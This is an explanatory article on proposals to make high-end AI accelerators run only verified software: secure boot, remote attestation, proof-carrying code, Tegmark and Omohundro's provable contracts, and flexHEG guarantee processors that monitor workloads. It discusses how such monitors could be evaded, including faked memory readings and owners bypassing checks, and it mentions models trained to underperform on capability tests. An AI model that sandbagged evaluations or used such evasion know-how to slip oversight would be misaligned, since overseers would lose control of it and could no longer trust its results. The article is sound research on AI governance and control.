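# Hardware that runs only verified software: proposals to constrain high-end AI chips provably

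## What it means for a chip to run only verified software

Modern AI systems run on accelerators, such as the graphics processors (GPUs) in data centres, which are built for the parallel arithmetic that neural networks need. Some AI safety researchers propose building the most powerful accelerators to run only verified software. Software crosses borders easily and costs almost nothing to copy, while AI chips are expensive and enormously difficult to make, as Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* (artificial general intelligence) argues. Leading AI developers need these chips in large numbers, and Petrie and Aarne (2025) add in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that the chips' supply chain is highly concentrated. A rule built into the chip could therefore reach developers whom a rule about software would miss.

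"Verified" has several meanings in this debate, and they support very different conclusions. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of the software that runs inside an AI server.

### The layers of an AI server

An AI server is a computer with ordinary processors (CPUs) and several accelerators attached. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) ran the experiments in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* on a typical one, with two CPUs and eight accelerators (Nvidia H100 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each). The chip designer fixes the accelerator's circuits at manufacture, and the buyer cannot change them.

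The layer above the circuits is firmware, which NIST, the US standards institute, describes as software that gives low-level control of a device's hardware. Nvidia writes and signs all the firmware that runs on an H100, according to its white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023). The chip's owner can install a newer version of the firmware but cannot replace it with their own.

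The driver is the program on the CPU that applications use to reach the accelerator. Nvidia writes it too, but whoever runs the machine chooses and installs the version. Nvidia has published the source code of the part that runs inside the operating system but has kept much of the rest closed.

Customers supply the software at the next layer, which includes kernels. A kernel in this context is a small program that thousands of threads on the accelerator execute at once, not the core of an operating system. Anyone can write one. Nvidia's *Understanding PTX, the Assembly Language of CUDA GPU Computing* describes how this code is usually translated in two stages. A compiler turns the programmer's code into an intermediate language, and a second step turns that into instructions for a particular model of GPU. The driver can carry out the second step when the application starts, so the exact instructions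 a chip executes may not exist until the program is on the customer's machine. This matters for any scheme that approves programs in advance.

The weights, the learned numbers of a neural network, come last. An AI developer produces them by training and can swap one set for another at will. The chip reads them as data, as it would a table of temperatures.

### One start-up, step by step

Manufacturers already use secure boot, a start-up check that lets a device load only firmware signed with an approved key. To sign a file, a company computes the file's hash, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file, and combines it with the company's secret private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that file.

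When Nvidia's H100 starts up, it checks its firmware in stages and does not run any that fails a check. Gu and colleagues reconstructed much of this process by monitoring the traffic between Nvidia's drivers and the chip. First, a small security processor runs code that Nvidia fixed in read-only memory. This code checks the signature on the processor's own firmware, and on some boards a separate security chip checks it as well. The driver then tells the security processor where to find the firmware for a second controller, which manages the whole GPU, and supplies the hashes, public keys and signatures that go with it. The security processor copies the first piece of that firmware and verifies its signature before the piece can start. That piece then loads the main firmware into the GPU's memory, checks it and hands over control.

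Many devices also have rollback protection. As Petrie and Aarne describe it, the device runs only firmware whose version number exceeds a value in secure memory, so an owner cannot go back to an old release that is validly signed but has a known flaw.

All these checks depend on the root of trust, the small part of the chip that holds the keys and acts first. No earlier component can check it, so NIST states in its glossary entry *roots of trust* that such components "must be secure by design".

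Secure boot blocks unapproved firmware, but a remote party cannot use it to learn which approved firmware the chip loaded. Measurement provides that information by computing a component's hash and storing it where the component cannot alter it. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) describes a cascade in which each layer measures the next before starting it. In its example, read-only code measures the program that loads the operating system, and that program measures the operating system's core.

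Remote attestation sends the record to an outsider in a signed report. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish the attester (the device), the verifier (which appraises the report) and the relying party (which acts on the result). At the factory, Nvidia burns a private key unique to each H100 into the chip's fuses and, according to Nertney, destroys all other copies. At start-up, the GPU combines this fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key for signing reports. The verifier sends a random number of at least 128 bits, which the GPU must include in its reply so that an old report can't be passed off as new. The GPU returns a signed report containing 64 records, each holding the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration.

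The verifier follows a chain of five certificates up to Nvidia's root certificate and checks with an Nvidia service whether any has been withdrawn. It then downloads Nvidia's file of expected hashes for that driver and firmware and compares them with the report. If even one doesn't match, the verifier concludes that the GPU is not in the expected state. If they all match, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists some of the results: the hardware model, whether secure boot is on, and whether the driver and firmware versions match their reference files. In Nvidia's larger GB200 systems, the network switches also attest, using keys that Nvidia certifies.

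The relying party still has to decide what to do with a clean report. For example, an AI developer's server might release the key to an encrypted model only to machines that pass. Nvidia largely defines what counts as passing. Even a verifier on the customer's own premises fetches the reference values and certificate status from Nvidia's service, according to Intel's documentation for its own attestation product.

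A matching hash also identifies a file without revealing what the file does. Most of the code inside the H100 is closed, so outsiders can confirm that the right firmware loaded and still be unsure how it works. For example, Gu and colleagues could not determine which of two on-chip processors produces the attestation report, because an Nvidia talk and Nvidia's patents name different ones. They considered the difference harmless because both processors lie inside the trusted part of the chip.

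### Signed, attested, proved

Keep the Future Human cites mobile phones as a precedent because they install only approved system software. "Verified" here means that an approved party has signed the code. IFP, a think tank that wants public funding for verification hardware, defines "verify" as to "produce highly reliable evidence about" claims concerning AI development and use, which is closer to measurement and attestation. Computer scientists who work on formal verification use the word to mean a machine-checked mathematical proof that a model of the system meets a written specification. The developers of seL4, an operating-system core with such a proof, point out that testing can reveal bugs but only a proof can show that there are none.

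A very small program can show how these meanings differ. Nvidia's article on compilation includes a kernel that adds two lists of numbers. Each thread computes its position in the lists, checks that the position is below the list length *n*, and if so adds the pair of numbers there. The check is needed because threads come in blocks of a fixed size. With lists of 1,000 numbers and blocks of 256 threads, the programmer has to launch four blocks, or 1,024 threads. The check stops the last 24 threads from writing past the end of the list into memory that may hold something else.

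Suppose a programmer deletes the check and tests the program on lists of 1,024 numbers. There are no surplus threads, so every test passes. A reviewer who relied on those tests could sign the program, and a chip that required signatures would then run it. A chip that measured kernels but didn't require signatures would also run it and report its hash accurately. The hash would give the remote party strong evidence of which program had loaded, but wouldn't reveal the fault.

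If the check is restored, a student can prove that the program adds the lists and changes no other memory. The proof is valid even if no one has signed the file, but a chip that requires signatures would reject the unsigned program. If a chip kept no measurements, outsiders would have no evidence that it had run this version rather than the faulty one.

The example is hypothetical because secure boot on the H100 covers only firmware. An H100 that has passed every start-up check will still run any kernel its user compiles.

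A proof about a program constrains a chip only if some mechanism stops the chip from running unproven programs. An approved party could check proofs and sign only the programs that pass. The chip would then only need to check the signature, but everyone would have to trust the signer to be honest and careful. Alternatively, the chip could check the proof itself, as in proof-carrying code, where a program arrives with a proof of its compliance. Outsiders could use attestation to learn which of these checks a given chip enforces.

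### What a formal proof contains

A formal proof about software involves a model, a specification, a set of assumptions, the proof itself and a checker. For the list-adding kernel, all five fit in a few lines.

The model is a mathematical description of the machine. In it, each block has *B* threads, thread *t* of block *k* computes the position *i* = *k* × *B* + *t*, and reads and writes affect memory in defined ways. The specification is the property to be proved, which is that when all threads have finished, *c*[*i*] = *a*[*i*] + *b*[*i*] for every *i* from 0 to *n* − 1, and no other memory has changed. The plus sign in this property means addition with the chip's rounding. The assumptions are that each list has room for *n* numbers, the lists do not overlap, the programmer has launched at least *n* threads, *i* never exceeds the largest integer the chip can store, and the circuits behave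 as the model describes.

The proof uses the fact that *t* is always smaller than *B*, which makes *k* and *t* the quotient and remainder of *i* divided by *B*. Two different threads therefore never share a position, so they never write to the same place. The positions run from 0 upwards without gaps, so with at least *n* threads, every position below *n* has a thread to fill it. The check stops all the other threads from writing. A program called a proof checker can confirm each of these steps against a fixed set of logical rules. The seL4 team uses one named Isabelle/HOL.

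Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. The checker only tests whether a rule permits each line, so its work grows roughly with the length of the proof. Whoever searches for the proof has to choose a move at every line. With ten plausible moves per line, a 20-line proof is one of 10^20 possible paths, but the checker tests only 20 lines. Experience and good software cut the search down a great deal, but no general method can decide for every program whether it meets its specification. The recipient of a proof doesn't need to trust whoever found it, because a wrong proof fails the check regardless of its origin.

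The checker cannot test whether the assumptions hold in the world or whether the specification captures what people wanted. The standard example is a textbook routine for searching a sorted list. Jon Bentley had proved it correct on paper and tested it, but it still contained a bug, as Bloch reported in *Extra, Extra* (2006). The routine finds the middle of a range by adding the two ends, *l* + *r*, and halving the sum. According to Microsoft's *Does your binary search work?* (2006), it breaks when the sum exceeds the largest integer the machine supports. For ordinary 32-bit integers that limit is 2,147,483,647, so the routine can fail on lists of about a billion entries or more. Writing *l* + (*r* − *l*)/2 instead fixes the bug. According to *a survey of binary search*, programmers later argued about whether the fault lay in the algorithm or in the integer type. Bentley's reasoning was sound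 for a model with unlimited integers, which real machines do not have. The assumption about the size of *i* in the list-adding proof guards against the same mistake.

Larger proofs depend on more conditions. The assumptions in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* include that about 340 lines of low-level code for ARM processors are correct, and that the hardware works as modelled and has not been tampered with. The seL4 proof that secrets do not leak covers only the channels in its model, which excludes timing, according to the seL4 project. The proofs do extend to the binary code on supported processors, so, unlike most proofs about source code, they do not depend on a correct compiler. Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* against taking the word "verified" at face value, because one project may have shown only that its program never divides by zero, while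 another may have shown that every possible behaviour matches the specification.

For AI chips, the hardest choice may be what the proof must establish. A kernel proven to multiply matrices correctly will do so for any weights, whether the network designs vaccines or weapons, so correct arithmetic alone doesn't limit what an AI system does. It is also uncertain whether the physical chip matches the model of it used in the proof, both when it leaves the factory and after years with an owner who may want to alter it. Someone also has to write a specification and find a proof for each new kernel and firmware update before it can run, and the industry changes both constantly.

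## The argument for hardware that refuses unproved programs

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Omohundro, of Beneficial AI Research, expect AI to take over finding proofs, and to do it fast enough for the most powerful chips to run only proved software. They are concerned with an adversary more intelligent than any human, either an AI system pursuing its own ends or a person using one. Such an adversary would very likely find any weaknesses, so they consider a safeguard that only makes harm less likely inadequate. But no matter how intelligent it became, it could not prove a false statement or do something provably impossible.

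A program that checks proofs can be very small. One for Metamath, a language for formal mathematics, is 300 lines of Python. People would need to understand only the checker and the rule they want to enforce, so an AI system that nobody trusts could write the program being checked and its proof.

### From proofs to a global standard

Tegmark and Omohundro use the term *provable contract* for secure hardware that checks that an action complies with a formal rule before allowing it. The idea extends blockchain "smart contracts", programs that carry out a transaction only when set conditions hold, to physical machines such as drones, factory equipment and GPUs. *Provably compliant hardware* is a device controlled by such a contract. Their examples include a lock that opens only for the correct key, an aircraft that will not fly into buildings, and a GPU that will not run code without a proof.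 A *provable meta-contract* limits how people can create or change other contracts, for instance by fixing a voting procedure for amendments.

A provable contract can check cryptographic signatures as well as proofs about code. A chip that checked only signatures could be provably compliant if someone had proved that it checked them correctly, but it could still run programs about which nothing had been proved. Tegmark and Omohundro want GPUs to run only code that comes with proofs. On their path to safe AI, developers first use AI to discover algorithms and knowledge, then use AI to turn the results into proof-carrying code. In the third step, industry adopts a global standard for hardware and operating systems that run only proof-carrying code, with rules that match the risk.

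They compare this with drug licensing in the United States, where a company must satisfy experts at the Food and Drug Administration before selling a new drug. Under their scheme, the law would require every provider of sufficiently powerful hardware to ensure that the hardware would not run code without a proof of compliance. The comparison is loose, because the drug experts weigh evidence from trials rather than require a proof, and they can accept a drug with known side effects. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) says he wants harm to be impossible under the laws of physics, and that he does not mean proof that would persuade a judge.

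Tegmark and Omohundro treat the AI chip as one barrier among several. In their example, terrorists use AI to design a virus, order its DNA and spread it with drones. The design software would output only designs proven safe for humans, data-centre GPUs would run only certified AI programs, and the DNA synthesiser and drones would also require proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro would secure nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories first. They would then secure GPUs, the factories that make them and their supply chains, partly because controlling this sector could limit how fast the most advanced AI progresses.

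Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024), in *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects*, present the same idea as an alternative to a pause in AI development, which they consider unstable because other countries could continue. In their optimistic scenario, freely available AI models write verified replacements for the world's insecure software, and chipmakers use the same tools to design provably secure chips. GPU makers then change their hardware to run only "constrained models", and governments sign treaties that hardware enforces. The scenario does not include a way for a GPU to recognise a constrained model.

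*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) is more cautious. It accepts that other routes to strong guarantees may exist, whereas *Provably safe systems* has the subtitle "the only path to controllable AGI". Its 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and Goldhaber, so it is not independent support. The paper describes a family of methods that combine a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects and a verifier that produces a guarantee. Hardware plays a small part. The paper proposes starting with simple components, such as sensors and memory, with proofs grounded in physics, and building up from there, because attackers have already broken some formally verified systems through the underlying hardware. One worked example is a computing centre that must share out capacity under its contracts, obey legal caps on compute and keep unauthorised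 applications out.

### How proof-carrying code works

The chip rule depends on a technique from the 1990s. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) describes a way for an operating system to run a stranger's program inside its kernel, the core of the system, where one stray write can corrupt the whole machine. The programmer has to supply a proof that the program is safe. The system could instead check every memory access as the program runs, but that slows the program down. It could also accept only programs with a trusted signature, but trusted people make mistakes and occasionally act maliciously, as Necula points out in *Proof-Carrying Code*.

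The host (whoever will run the program) first publishes a safety policy. The policy includes a precondition, which states the facts the host guarantees when the program starts. It also includes a procedure that turns any program into a logical statement, called the verification condition, that is true only if the program is safe. Finally, it lists the inference rules that a proof may use.

The list-adding kernel shows how this works. Necula and Lee used an ordinary processor, the DEC Alpha, so the GPU version here is an illustration of their method. Suppose each number takes four bytes and the lists *a*, *b* and *c* begin at addresses *A*, *B* and *C*. The lists again hold 1,000 numbers, and each of the 1,024 threads, in four blocks of 256, carries out these steps:

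1. Compute the position *i* = 256*k* + *t*, where *k* is the block and *t* the thread within it.
2. If *i* ≥ 1000, go to step 6.
3. Read *a*[*i*].
4. Read *b*[*i*].
5. Write the sum to *c*[*i*].
6. Stop.

Without the guard in step 2, the last 24 threads would write to addresses *C* + 4000 to *C* + 4095, the 96 bytes immediately after the end of *c*. If another list of four-byte numbers came next in memory, the kernel would overwrite its first 24 entries. The same threads would also read the 96 bytes after the end of *a* and of *b*.

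Here rd(*x*) means "the program may read the number at address *x*" and wr(*x*) means "the program may write there". The host's precondition is that rd(*A* + 4*j*), rd(*B* + 4*j*) and wr(*C* + 4*j*) hold for every whole number *j* from 0 to 999. It grants no permission to write anywhere else.

The host's procedure now works backwards through the kernel. Step 6 is always safe. Step 5 is safe if wr(*C* + 4*i*) holds. Steps 4 and 3 add rd(*B* + 4*i*) and rd(*A* + 4*i*). Because of the guard in step 2, these three permissions matter only when *i* is below 1,000. Step 1 replaces *i* with 256*k* + *t*. The result is the condition to be proved:

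For every *k* from 0 to 3 and *t* from 0 to 255, if *j* = 256*k* + *t* is less than 1,000, then rd(*A* + 4*j*), rd(*B* + 4*j*) and wr(*C* + 4*j*) all hold.

The proof is short. Since *k* and *t* are non-negative whole numbers, *j* is too. The condition applies only when *j* is below 1,000, so *j* is between 0 and 999, and the precondition supplies all three permissions. Each thread has its own *i* and the permissions don't change during the run, so the proof holds whatever order the threads run in.

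If the programmer deletes step 2, the condition no longer includes "if *j* is less than 1,000". It must then hold for block 3 and thread 232, where *j* = 768 + 232 = 1,000, so it requires wr(*C* + 4000). The policy doesn't grant that permission, so the programmer can't supply a proof and the host rejects the kernel.

The author sends the code and the proof together. The host recomputes the condition from the code it received, then checks that the proof establishes that condition. A dishonest author therefore cannot get code accepted by attaching a valid proof of some easier statement. If somebody alters the code on the way, the condition usually changes and the old proof no longer establishes it. If the proof still passes the check, the altered code is safe too. The host needs no signature or outside authority, and after one successful check it can run the program any number of times.

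Necula and Lee tried this on packet filters, small programs that decide which network messages an application receives. Checking a proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds, once per program, and the filters then ran with no further overhead. In the online edition of the paper, Lee (1996) reports that finding a proof took about 5 to 10 seconds when the theorem prover needed no human help. Finding a proof thus took thousands of times longer than checking it, even for these filters, which contained no loops. A program with loops also needs invariants, which are statements that remain true each time a loop repeats.

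Necula and Lee described automating proof generation as one of the most serious obstacles to practical use. Their description of the processor leaves out the cache, timing and interrupts, so the proofs do not cover those.

### The same proof for a harmless and a dangerous model

Appel and Felten (2001) note that the early system enforced a simple rule about which memory a program may touch. A kernel that wrote zero into every entry of *c* would satisfy that rule. Appel and Felten extended the approach to a wide variety of security policies, and a host could demand a proof that the sums are correct. But correct arithmetic does not limit what an AI model does, and the matrix-multiplication kernel shows why.

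Much of the work in a neural network is matrix multiplication. A kernel takes a table of inputs *X*, which might represent a user's question, and a table of weights *W*. It computes each output as

*Y*[*r*, *c*] = *X*[*r*, 0] × *W*[0, *c*] + *X*[*r*, 1] × *W*[1, *c*] + … + *X*[*r*, *m* − 1] × *W*[*m* − 1, *c*].

A programmer proves the kernel correct by showing that the loop over the *m* terms stays within both tables and that after *s* rounds the running total equals the sum of the first *s* terms. The proof doesn't use the values in *W*, so it covers all tables of the right size, and the chip's owner needs only a single proof for all models that use the kernel.

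A network with just two weights might answer a request if its output is positive and decline if it is negative. Suppose a request is encoded as the inputs 3 and 1. With weights 1 and −2, the output is 3 − 2 = 1, and the network answers. With weights −2 and 1, the output is −6 + 1 = −5, and it declines. The kernel, its hash and its proof are identical in both cases. Two large models of the same design, one harmless and one that its developers have trained to help design pathogens, could likewise differ only in their weights.

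A rule about behaviour must cover the weights as well as the code. It would require the output *F*(*W*, *x*) to be acceptable for every input *x*, where *F* is the program and *W* is one particular set of weights. Before relying on a proof of this, the chip would have to confirm that it had loaded exactly those weights. Any further training would change *W* and require a new proof. Goldhaber and Omohundro mention Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for which *W* has about 405 billion entries. Because the chip reads weights like any other data, the rule would also have to govern which data an approved program may load.

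Direct proofs about large networks are also difficult because a standard technique can overestimate the range of possible outputs. The technique replaces each number with a range that is sure to contain it, then calculates the output range from those ranges. Omohundro himself gives an example in the discussion below his post with Goldhaber. If *x* lies between 0 and 1, then *x* − *x* is always 0, but a calculation that treats the two *x*'s as unrelated gives a range from −1 to 1. A commenter there argued that in a model like Llama such ranges would widen until they were useless. Omohundro replied that mathematicians have better ways of tracking related quantities, but granted that bounding the behaviour of complex networks may not be fruitful.

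Tegmark and Omohundro plan to avoid the problem by replacing the networks. They expect that powerful proof-carrying programs will generally not be neural networks, whose workings look "far too messy" for easy verification. They attribute the success of networks to training, which can improve the weights gradually by following small changes in error. In their view, a trained network is only one way of computing a result, and conventional software might be as fast. An AI system could write that software directly, or a second system could extract the algorithm from the trained network.

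Tegmark and Ziming Liu demonstrated the second method on a small problem, adding binary numbers. They trained a network to do the addition, then used an automatic tool to extract an equivalent Python program from it. They proved in Dafny, a language for verified programming, that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. This is evidence that learned weights can be converted into provable code. But addition has a short algorithm and a specification that everyone agrees on, and there is no known equivalent of either for a model that holds conversations. Tegmark suggests that most of a language model's weights store facts, so researchers could separate out a much smaller algorithmic part and prove things about that.

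Tegmark and Omohundro also acknowledge that an AI system able to turn all its own knowledge into code may need to be at least as capable as the AGI they want to control, which some researchers think would be too late. Until this conversion works, a chip that ran only proved programs could not run today's language models under any meaningful rule about behaviour. Developers could hardly train new ones either, because training means running a network before anyone has proved anything about it. The commenter who raised the problem of widening ranges thought it "near certain" that demanding proved replacements for every dangerous use would be cripplingly uncompetitive.

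### Does every safe system have a proof?

Tegmark and Omohundro base their claim that theirs is the only path on Gödel's completeness theorem, which is separate from his better-known incompleteness theorems. It states that if something is true in every structure that satisfies a set of axioms, it can be proved from those axioms. Computers have a finite number of states, so Tegmark and Omohundro argue that if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and that a sufficiently powerful AI system may well find that way.

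If a finite machine with a complete description is safe, a proof of its safety exists, and showing this doesn't require Gödel. A search can start with every state in which the machine can begin, add every state it can reach from those in one step, and repeat this until no new states appear. The search must end because the machine has a finite number of states. Its record then either proves that the machine never reaches a forbidden state or contains a route to one.

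An exhaustive search would take too long. One kilobyte of memory holds 8,192 bits, so it can be in 2^8192 different states, or about 10^2466. A computer that had checked a billion billion states every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^36 of them. The H100's main memory is 80 million times larger, and each additional bit doubles the number of states.

Practical proofs avoid the search by using a pattern. Someone describes a set of states that includes every starting state and no forbidden state, and that the machine never leaves. Every safe machine has such a set, such as the set of states it can reach. However, neither Gödel's theorem nor the search argument guarantees that anyone can describe the set briefly. The list-adding kernel has a proof of a few lines because all 1,000 positions follow one rule, but nobody knows of a comparable rule for billions of trained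 weights.

Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with length, and they propose splitting the task. If finding a proof of length *n* takes about 2^*n* attempts, two separate proofs of length 20 take about 2 million attempts in total, while one of length 40 takes about a trillion. They also point to the progress of machine-learning provers, which proved 56.5% of Metamath theorems in 2020 and 82.6% in 2022. Splitting works well on software that people have divided into functions, each with its own purpose, but it helps much less with a trained network, which has no such division.

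A failed search for a proof is therefore weak evidence of danger, because a safe program's proof may be too long or too hard to find. Linux already has a mild form of this problem. An automatic checker analyses extensions to the Linux core before they run, and Jia, Qin and colleagues report in *Rex* that it rejects some safe ones. The checker doesn't ask the programmer for a proof, so proof-carrying code could accept safe extensions that the checker rejects, if the programmer can prove them safe. A chip with the proposed rule would still reject safe programs that nobody could prove safe. An adversary also won't necessarily find every flaw, because the search for a flaw can take as long as the search for a proof.

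Like any formal proof, the argument also applies to a description of the chip rather than to the physical chip. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that proofs must extend to the physical device, and they list tamper detection and reliable sensors among the unsolved problems.

Goldhaber and Omohundro suggest a simple test of whether formal proof can apply to physical objects, which is to design a mechanical lock and prove that nobody can pick it. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had declined to be a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, bet $10,000 against a supporter's $1,000 that this would fail. He wins if no verified design with at least three physical copies exists by the end of 2026, or if an expert later picks the lock. The supporter has since put the chance of meeting the deadline below 10%, because no relevant project had started in the previous six months.

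### Who can write the rule?

Even with unlimited proofs and perfect hardware, somebody would have to state what the software must not do. For example, a formal rule that a model must not help a terrorist spread a virus would have to define "terrorist", "help" and "virus" in terms of the tables of numbers that the chip handles. A vaccine researcher and a terrorist may type the same question, receive the same answer and then do different things with it, so no rule about inputs and outputs alone can separate them. Dalrymple and colleagues want a mathematical model of the world for this reason, but they doubt that anyone could make a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable.

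Even much simpler concepts are hard to define formally. A photograph of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels consists of 3,145,728 colour values, and nobody can write a formula that turns those values into the probability that a person would see a dog. The closest substitute is a neural network trained on pictures of dogs. A proof that another network agrees with it would guarantee only that the second network is as accurate as the first.

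AI systems might translate a plain-language rule into a formal one, but people would then have to trust the translator, and the result could be as hard to read as the weights it was meant to govern. Tegmark and Omohundro want humans to do the translation, with help from AI. Dalrymple and colleagues describe how easily it can go wrong. Enforcing a ban on advice that a chatbot "believes" to be harmful requires a reliable way to read beliefs out of a network. A measurable proxy for harm may track it well until a capable system starts to optimise against the proxy. Hatfield-Dodds challenges anyone who thinks the job is feasible to write a specification that would block unsafe outcomes in a biology laboratory without also blocking legitimate research on biological risks.

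Omohundro replies that the first rules can be coarse. Every program could carry proofs that it stays within its memory, keeps private data private and doesn't run forever. Robots and vehicles could carry proofs that they won't crash into people. Dangerous facilities already have written safety rules, such as those of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for biohazard laboratories, and the first provable contracts could be machine-checkable versions of these rules. He thinks coarse constraints are enough to prevent the very worst outcomes and people can refine them later. *Provably safe systems* makes a similar case for cybersecurity, where it is fairly easy to specify that nobody can enter a computer without valid credentials.

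This answer is good for some machines but weaker for AI chips. A DNA synthesiser receives the sequence it is about to make, so a rule can refer to it directly, and the rule protects people whether or not any AI chip is restricted. An accelerator receives tables of numbers, and Omohundro's coarse software rules would make it reject the list-adding kernel without its guard but accept the matrix-multiplication kernel with any weights. These rules would make computers harder to break into, which matters if the intruder is an AI system, but they would not limit what a model on the chip does for its user.

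The rules that are easiest to state formally for an accelerator concern which file of weights the chip has loaded, how much computing it has done, where it is, and whether its permission to operate has expired. None of these rules refers to harm. Dalrymple and colleagues count location limits, time limits and remote off-switches for AI hardware among the early projects that need no complex specification.

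## Designs in which a second processor checks the workload

Rules about which weights a chip may load, or how much computing it may do, have no effect unless something at the chip checks them. The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would add a second, much smaller processor that watches the accelerator and applies the rules. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, call it the guarantee processor. They propose sealing it in a secure enclosure with the accelerator and its memory. An attempt to open the enclosure would erase the device's secret keys.

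The idea came from David "davidad" Dalrymple, lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* and a co-author of the flexHEG overview. In his original version, the device would enforce internationally agreed rules by itself. It would have no software bugs, resist all physical tampering and never need to report to an authority. He and his three co-authors on the overview now think that early versions cannot achieve this. A chip can't observe malicious intent, and nobody can yet define many safety properties precisely enough for a chip to check them. It would also be unreasonable to trust a device that much before it had been widely used. They therefore accept occasional physical inspections, which require a register of who owns each device and where it is.

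A flexHEG could be used for verification, in which the guarantee processor produces signed evidence of what the accelerator did and people decide how to respond. It could also be used for enforcement, in which the processor stops the accelerator from breaking a rule. Petrie and Aarne argue that a tamper-evident enclosure is enough for verification because it deters anyone who wants to cheat without getting caught. Enforcement also has to work against an owner who breaks the rules openly, so the enclosure must disable the accelerator before the owner can get around the checks.

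### What the guarantee processor can read and block

The guarantee processor could draw on several kinds of data. The accelerator's memory holds the weights and intermediate results. The kernels sent to the accelerator show which calculations its user requested. Network traffic shows how accelerators work together, and built-in counters record totals such as the number of arithmetic operations. Power use is hard to fake without changing the hardware, but it gives only a rough idea of the calculation. Petrie and Aarne favour combining sources, because a cheat would then have to falsify all of them consistently.

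They describe several ways to judge a workload from this data. The simplest is an audit, in which the device stores hashes of its memory at random moments and the developer later gives auditors the full memory contents, with the code and data that explain how one snapshot led to the next. This exposes the developer's secrets. A classifier on the device could instead look for patterns typical of forbidden workloads, but a determined developer could adjust a workload until it passed. Another option is to limit developers to software tools that leave out the forbidden operations. This is easier to check but forces developers to change how they work.

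Petrie and Aarne would put most research effort into *dynamic declaration*. The developer's software declares each operation as it happens, for example "multiply tables *X* and *W* and store the result in *Y*", and the guarantee processor checks the declarations against its own measurements. Together the declarations form a compute graph, a map of the calculations that produced each piece of data. Developers could declare the whole graph in advance for a network that always performs the same steps, but not for a mixture-of-experts model, which sends different inputs through different parts of the network.

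The guarantee processor could test a declaration by repeating a random sample of the work. Petrie and Aarne suggest making this processor about as powerful as one of the 192 computing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip. Suppose the work comes in equal blocks and the guarantee processor has a 1 in 192 chance of recomputing each one. If the accelerator falsifies one block, the chance that it escapes detection is 191 in 192. If the accelerator falsifies 1,000, the chance that all escape is (191/192)^1000, about 0.5%. Sampling would therefore expose a large hidden training run but could easily miss a single altered result. Sampling also depends on reading the accelerator's real memory, and Petrie and Aarne warn that a skilled attacker may be able to fake readings that pass through several components on the way to the guarantee processor.

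Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that each accelerator would add 10 kilobytes of records to the graph every second. A cluster of 100,000 would add a gigabyte per second, so each device could keep only a summary of the whole graph.

A guarantee processor that only measures the workload can report what it finds but cannot intervene. If it also controls the accelerator's inputs and outputs, it can refuse to load a program, stop a training run that reaches a computing limit, or prevent the transfer of finished weights to an unapproved machine. It could also halt training if the developer skipped a required test of the model's abilities, or if the model scored above a set level. Petrie and colleagues concede that developers might train a model to underperform on such tests, and they call preventing this a very difficult open problem.

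### The interlock on the data path

Petrie and Aarne prefer to give the guarantee processor this control through an interlock, a component on the only path by which data and instructions enter the accelerator. The accelerator can then be treated as a black box, because even if its designer has hidden something inside it, it can receive weights and pass on results only through the interlock. The system would also be easier to add to a new type of accelerator, because engineers would need to know less about how that accelerator works.

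The interlock can encrypt everything that leaves the enclosure. Before a job starts, the operator declares which devices may send data to which others. Each guarantee processor creates a random key for its outgoing data and sends that key, in encrypted form, only to the approved recipients, so other machines that intercept the data can't read it. The guarantee processors can therefore identify which accelerators are working together, which matters because one accelerator's share of a huge training run may look like ordinary matrix multiplication. However, each sender uses a single key for all its recipients, so an attacker who broke into one device could read the data of every sender whose key that device held, and could also forge messages from those senders.

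The closer the interlock is to the accelerator's circuits, the more data it has to handle. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes per second with its memory and 900 with neighbouring accelerators over Nvidia's NVLink, but only 128 over the route to the wider network. Petrie and Aarne estimate very roughly that encrypting the NVLink traffic would take computing power equal to 3% of the chip's own, and encrypting the memory traffic 11%.

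They consider the network card the most promising place for outside engineers to build an interlock, both for this reason and because data-centre operators can replace the card. But in Nvidia's NVL72, a rack of 72 accelerators, the accelerators communicate with each other over NVLink, so an interlock on the card would cover traffic between racks but not within one. The server's CPU also sends kernels to the accelerator without using the network card. The enclosure would therefore have to contain the CPU and every accelerator that shares those direct connections, or the NVLink switches would need guarantee processors of their own.

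### Four ways to add a guarantee processor

Petrie and Aarne compare designs that build the guarantee processor into new accelerators with three faster alternatives.

| Route | Security | Access to data | Dependence on the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated hardware: part of the chip or its circuit board | Highest, because attackers can hardly alter signals inside a chip | Fullest | High: the manufacturer must redesign each type of accelerator |
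| Retrofitted hardware: a new network card or plug-in device | Lower, because an owner can more easily separate it from the accelerator | Network traffic and memory, though an attacker may fake some readings | Lower, but data-centre operators must cooperate |
| Firmware: new code for processors already on the accelerator | Limited to the protection the existing chip has | Potentially direct access to the chip's state | High: the manufacturer must sign the code |
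| Software: a program on the server's CPU | Lowest against an owner with physical access | Records of the code and data that the user loads | Lowest: outsiders can write it, though it relies on keys built into CPUs and GPUs |

The software approach can provide evidence but can't enforce a rule, because a developer can run a different program. Firmware could do more, since Nvidia reportedly puts 10 to 40 small control processors on each GPU, one of which has full access to the GPU's memory controllers. But outsiders would find it hard to confirm what new firmware did on a chip whose design is secret.

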